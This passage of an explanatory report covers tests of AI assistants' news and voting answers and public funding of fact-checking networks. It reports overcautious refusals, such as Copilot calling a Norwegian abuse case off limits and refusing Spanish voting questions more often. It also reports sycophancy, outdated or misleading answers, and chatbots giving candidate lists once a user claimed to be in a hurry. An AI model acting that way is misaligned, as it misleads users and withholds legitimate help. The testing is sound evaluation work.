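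In one answer, Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A volunteer on Cofacts could make the same mistake, but other volunteers could see the reply and respond to it, whereas usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer.

Many of the factual errors came from old information. Several weeks after Pope Francis died, three assistants still named him as pope in some answers, and Copilot did so while also giving the date of his death. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006. A significant issue other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

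Other answers were misleading because they left out information. ChatGPT's answer to VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Researchers had studied only 29 of the 219 events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer therefore suggests a share of about 11%, when the share among the events studied was about 86%.

Readers will seldom catch such errors. Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the test, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. Assistants that answer almost everything will also answer when the evidence is thin. Some of the refusals were mistakes,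 as when Copilot told NRK that a major Norwegian abuse case was off limits.

### Improvement since the first BBC test

The BBC ran its first test in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. Its own journalists graded 362 answers in that test and 237 in the later 2025 test, so only the BBC's results allow a comparison over time. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large, though answers to the same question tend to have similar faults, which makes the samples less informative than their size suggests.

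Most of the improvement was in areas other than factual accuracy. The share of answers that seriously confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the share with too little context fell from 22% to 13%. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The overall rate of significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Gemini's rate fell from 46% to 25%, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

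Two changes in method make the tests harder to compare. The first test used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which would tend to hide progress. But the organisers of the second test had to fix the questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer developing stories, which assistants are known to handle badly. That would tend to exaggerate progress. Nobody has measured how far the two effects cancel out.

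### How far the results still apply

The test, now a year and a half old, used ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini running on 2.5 Flash. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default by the time the results came out in October 2025, and both companies have released much stronger models since. The mid-2025 percentages are therefore a poor guide to how assistants perform today. The kinds of error are more likely to have lasted, since a newer model can still pick an old article or give a link that doesn't support its claim.

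The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome. They want AI companies to ask permission before using their journalism, to link to it prominently and to send readers back to their sites. Errors can also hurt them directly, as 42% of British adults in a survey cited by the BBC and EBU said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one company over another, but the journalists still knew that a machine had written every answer. Journalists may also be stricter about missing nuance than ordinary readers.

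Some criteria depend more on the journalists' judgement than others. Anyone can check whether Francis was pope in late May 2025 or whether a link works. Whether an answer has enough context is a judgement, and Suspilne's journalists may judge it differently from NPR's. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. There were only about 120 answers per broadcaster, so chance explains some of that spread, but not all of it. The rest could come from differences in language, in the material available online or in how strict the journalists were, and the test was not designed to separate these causes.

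The choice of questions also limits the results. The BBC and EBU took them from popular searches, but preferred subjects that most of the participating broadcasters had covered. They did not choose questions to be difficult or to trick the assistants. Still, at least four of the 30 were about Donald Trump, and the list had more contested politics than most people's daily questions. The 45% figure applies to international news, not to everything people ask a chatbot.

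The most important omission is a comparison group, since the journalists did not grade human-written answers or short news articles by the same five criteria. The BBC and EBU accept that newsrooms make the same kinds of error, and the *Panorama* edit was a serious example. Without scores for human work, it is hard to say how much worse the assistants were than the news their users would otherwise have read. The broadcasters reply that newsrooms have ways to find, admit and correct their mistakes, while a user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot usually never receives a correction. This is a fair point about accountability, but it doesn't show which source is more accurate.

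### The toolkit and the companies' response

The BBC and EBU published a toolkit for AI developers alongside the results. It describes what a good answer to a news question looks like and sorts errors into types. These include invented links, false claims that a broadcaster has not covered a subject, refusals to answer legitimate questions, an overconfident tone, and sycophancy, which here means giving users the answer their wording seems to invite. Developers could build an automatic test from this list more easily than from a single percentage. Use of the toolkit is voluntary, and no company has to publish how its product performs.

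The companies said little in public about the findings. Reuters' coverage at the time relied on earlier statements. In these, Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce invented answers. Later improvements are also difficult to attribute to the test, because the companies were updating their models anyway.

A complaint about one specific error had a clearer result. In December 2024, Apple's AI summaries of phone notifications included a headline under the BBC's name that the BBC never wrote. It falsely said that the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. The error was easier to point to than a fault spread across thousands of private chats because many people had seen the same false headline, and Apple could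 switch the feature off.

The EBU (2025) wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis and was pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism. In July 2026 it was still using the 2025 figures in its campaign, according to Advanced Television. The amount of work involved is probably one reason. A test that needs 271 journalists is too slow for products that change every few months, and the BBC and EBU say the method must change before it can work as a regular benchmark, let alone as a form of public oversight.

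### Voting questions before the US midterms

Other organisations have run newer tests, mostly about elections. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported that the research company Forum AI had put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. By contrast, the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, from August, found that answers to voters' questions had become technically accurate but were often incomplete and didn't consistently send people to official state websites. The two tests used different questions, so both results may be right.

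The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the largest test for a non-profit group, Innovating for the Public Good. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* describes 151,872 answers collected by late October from seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features in Google search. The questions covered 63 close races and used the exact wording of popular suggestions in Google's search box, so they were closer to what voters type than the broadcasters' questions, which included a request for particular sources.

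In an October sample of answers from seven AI assistants about how to vote, 13.9% were out of date or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or out of date in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven assistants answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

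The 45% and 13.9% figures can't show whether assistants improved after the broadcasters' test, because the 45% includes weak sourcing and missing context, while the 13.9% counts only outdated or wrong facts. Also, only two of the broadcasters' four assistants appear in the published ranking of voting errors, and the broadcasters did not test Claude. The voting questions do leave less room for a journalist's judgment in grading, since a registration deadline, for example, has one official answer.

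In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, assistants refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of questions about voting in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the links to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. The broadcasters had also found that assistants left out links more often in other languages than in English.

McQue (2026) reported these results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also ran its own small test. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR posed as three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the voter claimed to be in a hurry, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave lists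 of candidates to the liberal and the conservative but not to the independent. Gemini refused all three.

OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately tried to draw out a particular response, which is not how most people use ChatGPT. This is a reasonable argument against treating the lists as typical, but a weaker defence of the refusals, which a user could get past by claiming to be in a hurry. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that Claude's two lists had only applied the criteria in NPR's prompts. It also said that requests for voting recommendations made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week in September. That figure is relevant to NPR's test but not to the one-in-three error rate, which concerned deadlines and procedures.

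On the error rate, Anthropic argued that the researchers had collected some answers through an interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good said it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar. The comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot verify it. If the safeguards were missing, the results would be less relevant to ordinary users of Claude but would still matter for people who use other companies' products built on it.

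In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would use official voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Some of the October answers may predate this change, and answers from the developer interface may not have used the new data at all. Anthropic also revised Claude's standard instructions for handling requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Meta gave only a general statement about its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which runs Grok, did not respond to NPR.

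## Public money for fact-checking networks in Europe and North America

Governments can fund fact-checking without owning a newsroom, usually by giving grants to organisations that already do it. The European Union's main channel is the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), whose members count how many of their fact-checks each month concern AI-generated content. Canada funds a research network, French officials respond to false claims themselves, and the United States withdrew much of its support in 2025.

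### What the European hubs do

EDMO has a central team and 15 national or regional hubs, which cover all 27 EU countries as well as Moldova, Norway and Ukraine, according to EDMO. Each hub is a partnership of at least two organisations, at least one of which must be a fact-checker or a media company's fact-checking unit. The others are often universities or media-literacy groups.

*Accelerating the best use of technologies* (2025) is the latest call for hub proposals from HaDEA, the agency that manages this money for the European Commission, the EU's executive. It requires each hub to produce or contribute to at least 100 fact-checks, ten studies or investigations and five media-literacy campaigns or events over 18 months. That is five or six fact-checks a month, whereas the Taiwan FactCheck Center publishes about ten a week. A hub's fact-checkers may publish far more than the minimum, but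 the call also pays for much other work.

If the fake clip of the health minister spread in Slovakia, the hub's fact-checker would publish a rebuttal. Researchers at the hub might investigate whether the accounts that posted the clip had worked together, and trainers could use the clip in a class. Before an election, hubs also join meetings of a rapid response system, through which civil society groups alert platforms to posts or accounts they consider a threat to the vote. The platforms decide how to respond under their own policies.

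EDMO also publishes a weekly briefing and a monthly report on disinformation. In October 2026, both covered unrest in several European countries, which some government officials had blamed on a single mastermind. In *The Factory of Discord*, Cesarini (2026) urged caution about who was responsible. Cesarini chairs EDMO's executive board, so in at least this case a publicly funded network declined to endorse a convenient official theory.

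### Who receives the money and who decides

| Date | Recipient or purpose | EU money | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | First eight hubs | More than €11 million | |
| December 2022 | Six more hubs | About €8 million | |
| 2025 | Hub for Ukraine and Moldova | €1.29 million | Until 2027 |
| July 2025 (tender) | EDMO's central work | Up to €2.56 million | |
| October 2025 (call) | Hubs for 14 EU countries and Norway | €6 million, at most €750,000 each | 18 months |
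| March 2026 | European network of fact-checkers | €5 million | 30 months |
| April 2026 (call) | Shared research tools and data | €6 million | 24 to 30 months |

The early hubs received an average of about €1.3 million to €1.4 million each, based on figures in the European Commission's *Eight proposals selected to become the first hubs* (2021) and *Hubs of the European Digital Media Observatory* (2022). That is nearly twice the new maximum, although the grants may not have covered the same length of time.

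The EU reimburses half of a hub's eligible costs, or three quarters for small and medium-sized companies. At the 50% rate, a partnership has to spend €1.5 million to receive the full €750,000 grant, and find the other half elsewhere. It normally gets 65% of the grant (€487,500) at the start and the rest after the project ends. A university can manage this, but it is hard for a small fact-checker that has just lost income from Meta.

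A committee assisted by outside experts scores each proposal's relevance, implementation and impact out of five. A proposal needs at least three points on each and ten overall. HaDEA then funds the best proposals until the money runs out. The budget would cover eight hubs if each received the maximum grant. HaDEA planned to sign the new grants in September 2026.

In *Disinformation*, the French media news site Electron Libre asks why independent private media are largely absent from this system. It also objects that EU policy has grown from countering foreign campaigns into monitoring public debate and checking domestic politics. The rules allow companies to apply and a newspaper's fact-checking desk to serve as a hub's fact-checker, but a publisher might well decide that a grant covering half its costs isn't worth a 70-page application. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because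 hubs are asked to monitor the information environment in general, including election claims that may have nothing to do with a foreign state.

### Evidence of results

In 2021, the European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending, saw a risk that EDMO would not achieve its objectives, according to EUbusiness. Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors points to shortcomings in the European Action Plan* reports that the auditors found disinformation had been "tackled, but not tamed" under the wider EU policy. They criticised the EU for not updating its plan since 2018, even though the methods used to spread disinformation had changed.

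That audit appeared on 3 June 2021, eight days after the Commission announced the first hubs, so its warning concerns the design and not how the hubs have performed since.

The targets in the latest call aren't much use for judging performance either. They cover the number of fact-checks, studies, events and posts, and how many people see or react to them. A hub could meet every target without learning whether anyone who saw the minister's clip now knows that emergency care is still free. The call also includes surveys for hubs to run, but these are about how susceptible the public is to disinformation in general.

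### What the European Democracy Shield added

In November 2025, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief announced the *European Democracy Shield*, a package of measures against foreign interference and disinformation. They promised fact-checkers a new European network, with a shared database of fact-checks and protection against legal threats and harassment. The package also gave the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) a wider mandate to monitor elections and crises.

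For fact-checkers, the Shield was mostly a common name for projects the EU was already planning to fund. The €5 million call for the network had opened in April 2025 and closed in September, before the Shield was announced, and the European Commission's *Commission launches call for the continuation of the European Digital Media Observatory* (2025) dates from July.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network won the €5 million grant with seven partners and says it will pass on more than 60% of the money to fact-checking organisations over 30 months (EFCSN, 2026). That is at least €1.2 million a year, or about €44,000 for each EU country if divided evenly. Each share could pay for a lawyer or perhaps one journalist, but it can't replace the platform contracts that many of these organisations relied on.

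By late 2026 some of the money had reached fact-checkers. In July, EFCSN announced the recipients of grants for content, innovation and expansion. It also offered grants to organisations that add the full text of their fact-checks to the European database from 7 September until the project ends, according to its call. The database may prove to be the most useful part of the project. If it includes the Slovak rebuttal of the minister's clip, a fact-checker in Portugal who receives a dubbed version can find the original footage in minutes by matching claims across languages. Each rebuttal becomes more valuable as more organisations contribute.

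Another call, the European Commission's *Open call to advance understanding of information integrity in the EU* (2026), offered €6 million for shared research infrastructure.

The Shield also created a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU institutions and national governments exchange warnings and methods. Governments take part voluntarily. Fact-checkers, researchers and media organisations contribute through a separate Stakeholder Platform, which began a pilot on 29 September 2026, according to EDMO's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience launches the pilot phase* (2026). The Commission promises to respect their independence, but a fact-checker who advises governments about threats may also have to check claims by their ministers, and readers will want to know about both roles.

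### The next EU budget

Grants for hubs and fact-checkers run for months, while the EU plans its spending seven years at a time. For 2028 to 2034, the Commission has proposed €8.58 billion for AgoraEU, a programme for culture, media and civil society. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for €10.72bn cultural and journalism fund despite budget clash* (2026) reports that in November two European Parliament committees asked for €10.72 billion. They want 13.5%, about €1.45 billion, to go to news and journalism.

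National governments, which negotiate through the Council, want to spend less. In June, the Council's presidency proposed €7.295 billion. Culture Action Europe's *The Council’s MFF budget proposal* (2026) called this 33% less than Parliament's position, but the comparison seems to mix inflation-adjusted and unadjusted figures. In 2025 prices, the June proposal was about 23% below Parliament's €9.50 billion and 4% below the Commission's €7.61 billion.

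A proposal for a much deeper cut, of 30%, followed. C21Media's *European Commission’s Abbamonte slams 30% cut to AgoraEU fund* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's director of media policy had called it disproportionate. In Europa Nostra's *Joint Statement* (2026), cultural organisations asked the Council to reject it. In late November, Parliament's negotiators rejected a draft for the whole EU budget as too small, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). A final agreement isn't expected before 2027.

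Even a generous total budget wouldn't guarantee money for fact-checkers. *Europe's Democratic Resilience Under Pressure* (2026), published by EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit that would itself benefit from more funding, criticises the proposal for not making clear where the Shield's initiatives would get their money. It calls for a separate budget for groups that counter disinformation, so that they don't have to compete with news organisations for the same grants.

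### An information incident in Canada

Canada funds the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, which investigates specific events while they are happening. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a university-based project, coordinates the network's research groups. The Observatory's website lists Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry, as a funder.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory routinely collects public posts from the major platforms and publishes datasets and dashboards. When something disrupts the normal flow of information badly enough to risk harming the public, the network can declare an "information incident". Its members then study who is posting, how the material is spreading and how people are reacting. They publish updates as they learn more and a debrief at the end. The network issued eight updates on one incident, a tragedy that had set off calls for political violence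 in Canada and the United States.

An incident during Canada's 2025 federal election began with advertisements on X that used sensational headlines and copies of Canadian news pages to draw people into cryptocurrency scams. *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025), by DFRLab, a member of the network, describes a fake interview in which the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, appears to endorse an investment scheme called "Quantum AI". The same scheme had already targeted people in Australia and Britain.

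The campaign then spread to Facebook with AI-made pictures and video. Researchers found seven deepfakes of Prime Minister Mark Carney that imitated interviews on the broadcasters CBC and CTV and sent viewers to scam websites. The Media Ecosystem Observatory traced advertisements to Iceland, Czechia, India and the United States, and found that they became more numerous, more political and more sophisticated as the election approached. Because Meta blocks news links in Canada, Facebook users who saw a fake CBC interview could not see links to CBC's own reports on the platform.

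On 18 April, ten days before the vote, the Observatory warned that more than one in four Canadians had encountered fake political content, according to The Express Tribune's *Fake political social media content spikes in Canada ahead of elections* (2025). This figure covers much more than the scam advertisements. If it relies on people's own reports, it leaves out anyone who saw fake content and believed it was real.

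The Media Ecosystem Observatory's final report, *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election*, came out in October. It found no evidence of material covert foreign interference and concluded that nobody had compromised the election's integrity or outcome, though it judged that the United States and China had affected the political environment. The scam advertisements fit this conclusion, because their makers seem to have used politicians' faces to attract attention and make money. Without the investigation, a voter who learned that foreign accounts were paying for fake videos of Carney might reasonably have suspected an attempt to swing the election.

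The network could describe the advertisements but not remove them. It also can't declare an election unsafe; that falls to a separate panel of senior Canadian civil servants, which can warn the public during a campaign. CP24's *‘Instances’ of foreign election interference observed, but didn’t impact 2025 vote* (2025) reports that the government's review also found attempts at foreign interference but concluded that the vote was free and fair. The government pays for both bodies, so their agreement isn't fully independent confirmation, but outsiders can check the network's work using the data it publishes.

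### The French government answers for itself

In France, Viginum, an agency under the prime minister's national security secretariat, investigates foreign interference online. The foreign and defence ministries handle the public response (French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, 2024). If a French prankster had made the minister's clip, it would fall outside Viginum's remit, however many people believed it.

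Viginum also disregards openly expressed opinions. An official told The Record in early 2025 that the agency paid no attention to what Elon Musk said, though it was helping regulators investigate whether someone had manipulated X's algorithms.

The authorities watched one campaign that used fake copies of government and news websites for more than a year before exposing it, according to The Record. France accused Russian embassies of helping to spread the copies. Proving who is behind such a network can take a long time, and publishing early may reveal to its operators what investigators have found.

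At 1.22 in the morning on 5 February 2026, a reporter at the newspaper *Le Parisien* learned that someone had put his name and photograph on a fake article linking President Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* reports that the article had more than a million views by the time the site went offline later that day. Viginum, a French state agency, attributed the story to a campaign run by Russian military intelligence. But the reporter's warning came from NewsGuard, an American company, which suggests that a state agency still needs private groups to spot false stories first.

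The foreign ministry's X account, French Response, is much faster. It started in September 2025 and posts in English, with a good deal of sarcasm. To Vima's *The sickest burns on the internet right now* describes a reply posted two hours after the original that used a joke about Epstein to make its point. The account challenges Russian and American sources, including the White House. The ministry's spokesman, Pascal Confavreux, defended this by calling information "a new battleground", according to the Taipei Times (2026).

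Some of the account's posts respond to opinions rather than factual claims. When the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, criticised European culture in January 2026, the account replied with a table in which the EU did better than the United States on measures such as life expectancy and student debt. The figures may all be right, but French diplomats chose the measures. A professional fact-checker would have had to explain why those measures were the right test, or leave the remark unchecked.

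In *From soft power to digital firepower* (2025), an interview given soon after the French Response account launched, the researcher Maxime Audinet described it as part of France's move from monitoring and debunking towards a more offensive approach. Audinet also warned that the account would disappear without much consequence if it stopped after a couple of posts. It has lasted longer than that, and *France's 'French Response' uses memes and sarcasm to fight disinformation on X* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes it as part of a wider government strategy.

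A government account such as French Response has the advantage of being open about whose side it is on, so nobody will mistake it for a neutral judge. But as with the Taiwanese ministries' denials, people who distrust the government have little reason to believe it. A witty reply can also spread the original claim to people who had never seen it.

### The United States withdraws

On 18 April 2025, the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, announced that it was ending grants on misinformation and disinformation, along with grants on diversity. Two days earlier, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced the closure of the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, formerly called the Global Engagement Center.

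The government said it was protecting free speech. The NSF argued that research on misinformation could "infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights of American citizens", according to The Spokesman-Review. The agency cited an executive order that President Trump had signed on his first day in office. In it, he accused the previous administration of using the fight against misinformation as a pretext for censorship, Eos (2025) and MeriTalk report. Rubio gave the same reason for closing the State Department office.

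ThreatBeat's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* reports that the NSF cancelled around 430 grants worth $328 million. Nearly two dozen were in a group that included disinformation, election security and a cybersecurity scholarship programme. Research on false claims was therefore a small part of the cancellations, but researchers in the field had few other public funders of the NSF's size.

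Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for teaching people about AI more than a year before it was due to end. Zimmer and Miller (2025) report that Fiesler had thought the grant was "totally safe" and received no explanation for losing it. Fiesler suspected that the word "misinformation" in the project's summary was to blame.

The free-speech argument is serious when officials, or groups they fund, ask a platform to remove lawful posts, because a company that the government regulates may find such a request hard to refuse. The same concern applies to Europe's rapid response system, even though platforms there make the final decision. But studying how rumours spread or teaching a class on AI doesn't remove anyone's posts. The NSF cancelled grants because of their subject, without showing that each project had put pressure on a platform.

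Critics of the research also complained about a lack of openness. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported on several of the grants in 2023. Citing a House Judiciary Committee report, it says an NSF programme manager then suggested taking videos about the projects off YouTube. Publicly funded researchers should expect public scrutiny, and the suggestion looks evasive, but it isn't evidence that the projects censored anyone.

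Researchers answered partly by questioning the government's motives. One whose team lost grants wrote that it was no surprise for an administration that had risen to power on propaganda to stop paying people who study it. This explains the anger but doesn't answer the argument about speech. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren’s Statement on NSF Terminating Awards* (2025), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, more usefully defended merit review, in which experts judge proposals on their quality, and denied that Congress had asked for the changes. An elected government can reasonably choose which subjects to fund in future, but cancelling projects that have passed review and are halfway through their work is harder to justify.

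Mark Scott, a researcher at DFRLab, says in Civitates' *High stakes negotiation* that the loss of US government support has badly hurt European fact-checking groups and other digital organisations, and that many are struggling to stay open.

### Keeping the payer away from the verdict

Public funders have tried several ways to pay for fact-checking without influencing its conclusions. The simplest is to let outside experts help choose the recipients, as the EU does for its hubs. This makes it harder for officials to favor friends, and applicants must also explain in writing how they stay independent of public authorities. But the Commission still decides what the money is for, and in its latest call for proposals it asks hubs to study how platforms' policies affect information integrity and to adapt to the EU's needs under its platform laws. Because the Commission enforces those laws, it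 is paying for research on companies that it may later fine. This gives it some influence over which subjects the hubs investigate, though little over individual fact-checks.

The common rules have also been slow to develop. EDMO started in 2020, but the October 2025 call still asked hubs to help design an "independence framework" and to follow it "once in place".

HaDEA requires fact-checkers to name their funders, use the same method for every claim, avoid concentrating on one side and correct mistakes openly. Because these standards are published, readers can check whether a fact-checker follows them. They could detect one that examined only opposition politicians, for example, by counting whose claims it checked. But an organisation that follows every standard can still lose its grant.

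Multi-year grants are supposed to provide that protection, but the American ones failed as soon as a hostile government tested them. A grant's length matters less than whether the funder can end it early, as US public broadcasters learned when Congress took back money it had already approved. Europe's grants have not faced a similar test. A hub's grant lasts only 18 months, so its staff may have to start on the next application about halfway through.

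The €5 million European grant puts a professional body, the Standards Network, between the Commission and most of the fact-checkers. A government that disliked a rebuttal would find it difficult to punish the organisation that wrote it, because the network chooses who receives the smaller grants. But the network also sets standards for fact-checkers, represents them and now pays some of them, so it could come to favour established members over newcomers. The arrangement also depends on one grant, which ends in 2028.

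EU DisinfoLab proposes a permanent fund, run by an independent board of experts, that would give several years of flexible support and keep EU institutions at a distance. The model is the European Endowment for Democracy, which supports activists mostly outside the EU. Despite its name, the Endowment relies on regular contributions from governments and the Commission, so they still influence its total budget even though they are kept out of individual funding decisions. A fund with its own invested capital would be safer. To pay out €2 million a year, as the current fact-checkers' grant does, it would need about €50 million at a 4% return. That is roughly 0.6% of the Commission's proposed budget for AgoraEU.

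## What keeps these systems working as volume grows

Five of the systems described so far cover the main ways of paying for fact-checks and deciding which ones to publish.

| | X's Community Notes | Meta's user notes | Cofacts | BBC Verify | Grant-funded fact-checkers in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | X; writers and raters are unpaid | Meta; writers and raters are unpaid | Donors, occasional grants; volunteers are unpaid | Licence-fee payers | EU and other grants, platforms, donors |
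| Who writes | Volunteers and AI accounts | Users | Volunteers | Journalists | Journalists and researchers |
| Who decides to publish | Raters, through the bridging algorithm | Raters, through a similar algorithm | The author of each reply | Editors | Editors |
| Typical delay | About 18 hours from post to visible note (2024 data) | Not public | Seconds for a known message, often more than a day for a new one | Varies by story | Varies by story |
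| Work done by the busiest few | Six accounts wrote 55% of helpful notes (September 2026) | Not public | Nine accounts wrote about 80% of replies (to mid-2021) | About 60 staff shared it at launch | Varies by organisation |
| Use of AI | Writes about half of visible notes | Contributors may draft with it | Transcripts, preliminary answers, an assistant in development | The BBC tests other companies' assistants | Mostly research and translation |
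| Main weakness | Too few ratings per note | Outsiders can't check the results | Few regular editors | Staff numbers don't rise with demand | Short grants |

More false content strains each system at a different point. X has more draft notes than its raters can judge. Cofacts has no such queue, because replies appear as soon as they are posted, but it has few people to write them. Unless the BBC has money to hire, it can put more journalists on one story only by taking them off another. A European fact-checker may have enough staff this year and lose them when an 18-month grant runs out. A tool that helps one of these systems may therefore do nothing for another, just as faster drafting wouldn't help a fact-checker replace an expiring grant.

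### How much work each person can take on

Cofacts receives about 250 new messages a week. Split among the 12 active editors Chen reported, that is about 21 each. If the number of messages doubled and no editors joined, each would have about 42. At 20 minutes per reply, which is only a guess, each editor's unpaid work would rise from about seven hours a week to 14.

The average doesn't show how unevenly volunteers share the work. Up to mid-2021, one account wrote about 48% of all replies. If that were still true, one person would answer 120 of the 250 messages and the other 11 editors would answer about 12 each. If the number of messages then doubled and the busiest editor had no more time, the others would have to answer about 35 each, nearly three times as many.

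On X, the number of ratings limits how many notes can become visible. Suppose raters supply 20,000 ratings and writers propose 1,000 notes, so each note gets 20 ratings. Raters like the notes fairly well, with an average residual of 0.6. Under the core model's formula, each note scores 0.41 and becomes visible. If writers then propose 2,000 notes and the number of ratings stays the same, each note gets 10 ratings and scores 0.32. That is below the 0.40 threshold, so the number of visible notes falls from 1,000 to zero.

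The real effect is much milder, because raters don't spread themselves evenly and X's newer second model can publish notes with fewer ratings. But X's data show the same pressure. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, found that the number of proposed notes grew by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the total number of ratings hardly changed, so ratings per note fell by 35%. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, the number they treat as the practical minimum for Helpful status.

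The number of helpful notes per day has grown by 86% since AI note writers arrived. Miller and colleagues attribute this partly to more careful use of ratings. Their Community Writer gets nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as everyone else combined, though its early deletions account for some of that. Choosing drafts better can therefore add many visible notes, while adding more drafts of the usual quality would add few. This will work only as long as the AI can find posts on which opposing raters are likely to agree.

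### Counting claims instead of messages

Fact-checkers' workload depends more on the number of different claims than on the number of messages. If 10,000 people forward the clip of the health minister, fact-checkers need to write one rebuttal, but if someone invents 100 different announcements and each reaches 100 people, fact-checkers need to write 100. At Cofacts, an extra 250 messages a week would add nothing to the editors' workload if the chatbot recognised them all as copies.

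ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reviewed posts on X about the Israel–Hamas war and found that about 2,000 debunked posts repeated only 200 claims. Roughly 80% of the posts had no note, but more than half of the claims had a published note on at least one post. If X had shown those notes under every post with the same claim, the share of posts with a note might have risen from about 20% to below 60%, assuming that each claim appeared in a similar number of posts.

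X already copies notes about an image or video to other posts that contain it. When this began in 2023, the company said it would "err on the side of precision", according to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*, so it expected to miss some copies. ProPublica found debunked images and videos that had a note on one post but not on another.

### Matching new posts to old answers

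Text is harder to match than a copied image because people can make the same claim in different words. Arora and colleagues tested whether software could reuse X's notes on Bluesky, a smaller social network. They began with 961 pairs of English-language posts and helpful notes from one week in May 2026, which contained 734 distinct claims. They then removed notes that depended on a particular author, image or video, and 340 claims remained after a final check.

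Of these 340 claims, 140 also appeared on Bluesky within two weeks. When 48% of the matching Bluesky posts appeared, X's raters had already approved a note on the claim, so Bluesky readers could have seen it immediately.

The team's system first discards posts that have little in common with any note, in wording or meaning. It then finds the three notes closest in meaning to each remaining post. Finally, a language model reads the new post, the note and the post the note was originally written for, and judges whether the note would help keep a reader from being misled.

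The first two steps kept 99% of the known matches, but the language model in the third step rejected many of them, leaving 70%. This figure is probably too high, because the team had found the known matches with similar search methods. When the researchers ran the system on new posts and checked 186 of its proposed matches, the note applied to the post in 73% of cases.

In one of the paper's examples, a post says only that "that guy" is sorry because he got caught. The system matched it with a note about a celebrity's apology, although nothing in the post identified the celebrity. Timing can also cause problems, since a correction of today's temperature may be irrelevant to a forecast for tomorrow. People find these judgements hard too. The two researchers who checked the 186 matches agreed on only 74% of them before discussing their answers.

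Laboratory tests can make matching look easier than it is. In *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025), a small open model was 96.9% accurate at judging whether two claims matched. But half of the 1,000 test pairs were matches, whereas matches are rare on a social network. Suppose a model that is right 97% of the time checks 10,000 pairs, of which 300 match. It correctly accepts 291 matches but also accepts 291 of the 9,700 pairs that don't match, so half of the matches it reports are wrong.

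Matching software is therefore good enough to suggest an old rebuttal, but a person should confirm that it fits. This would still save a lot of work, because a rater who only has to decide whether an approved note applies to a new post doesn't need to check the note's sources again. Meta already asks its contributors to make this decision about nearly identical posts. Cost is a smaller obstacle, as Arora and colleagues estimate that their system costs about $151 in AI fees per million posts.

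### AI rewording and altered videos

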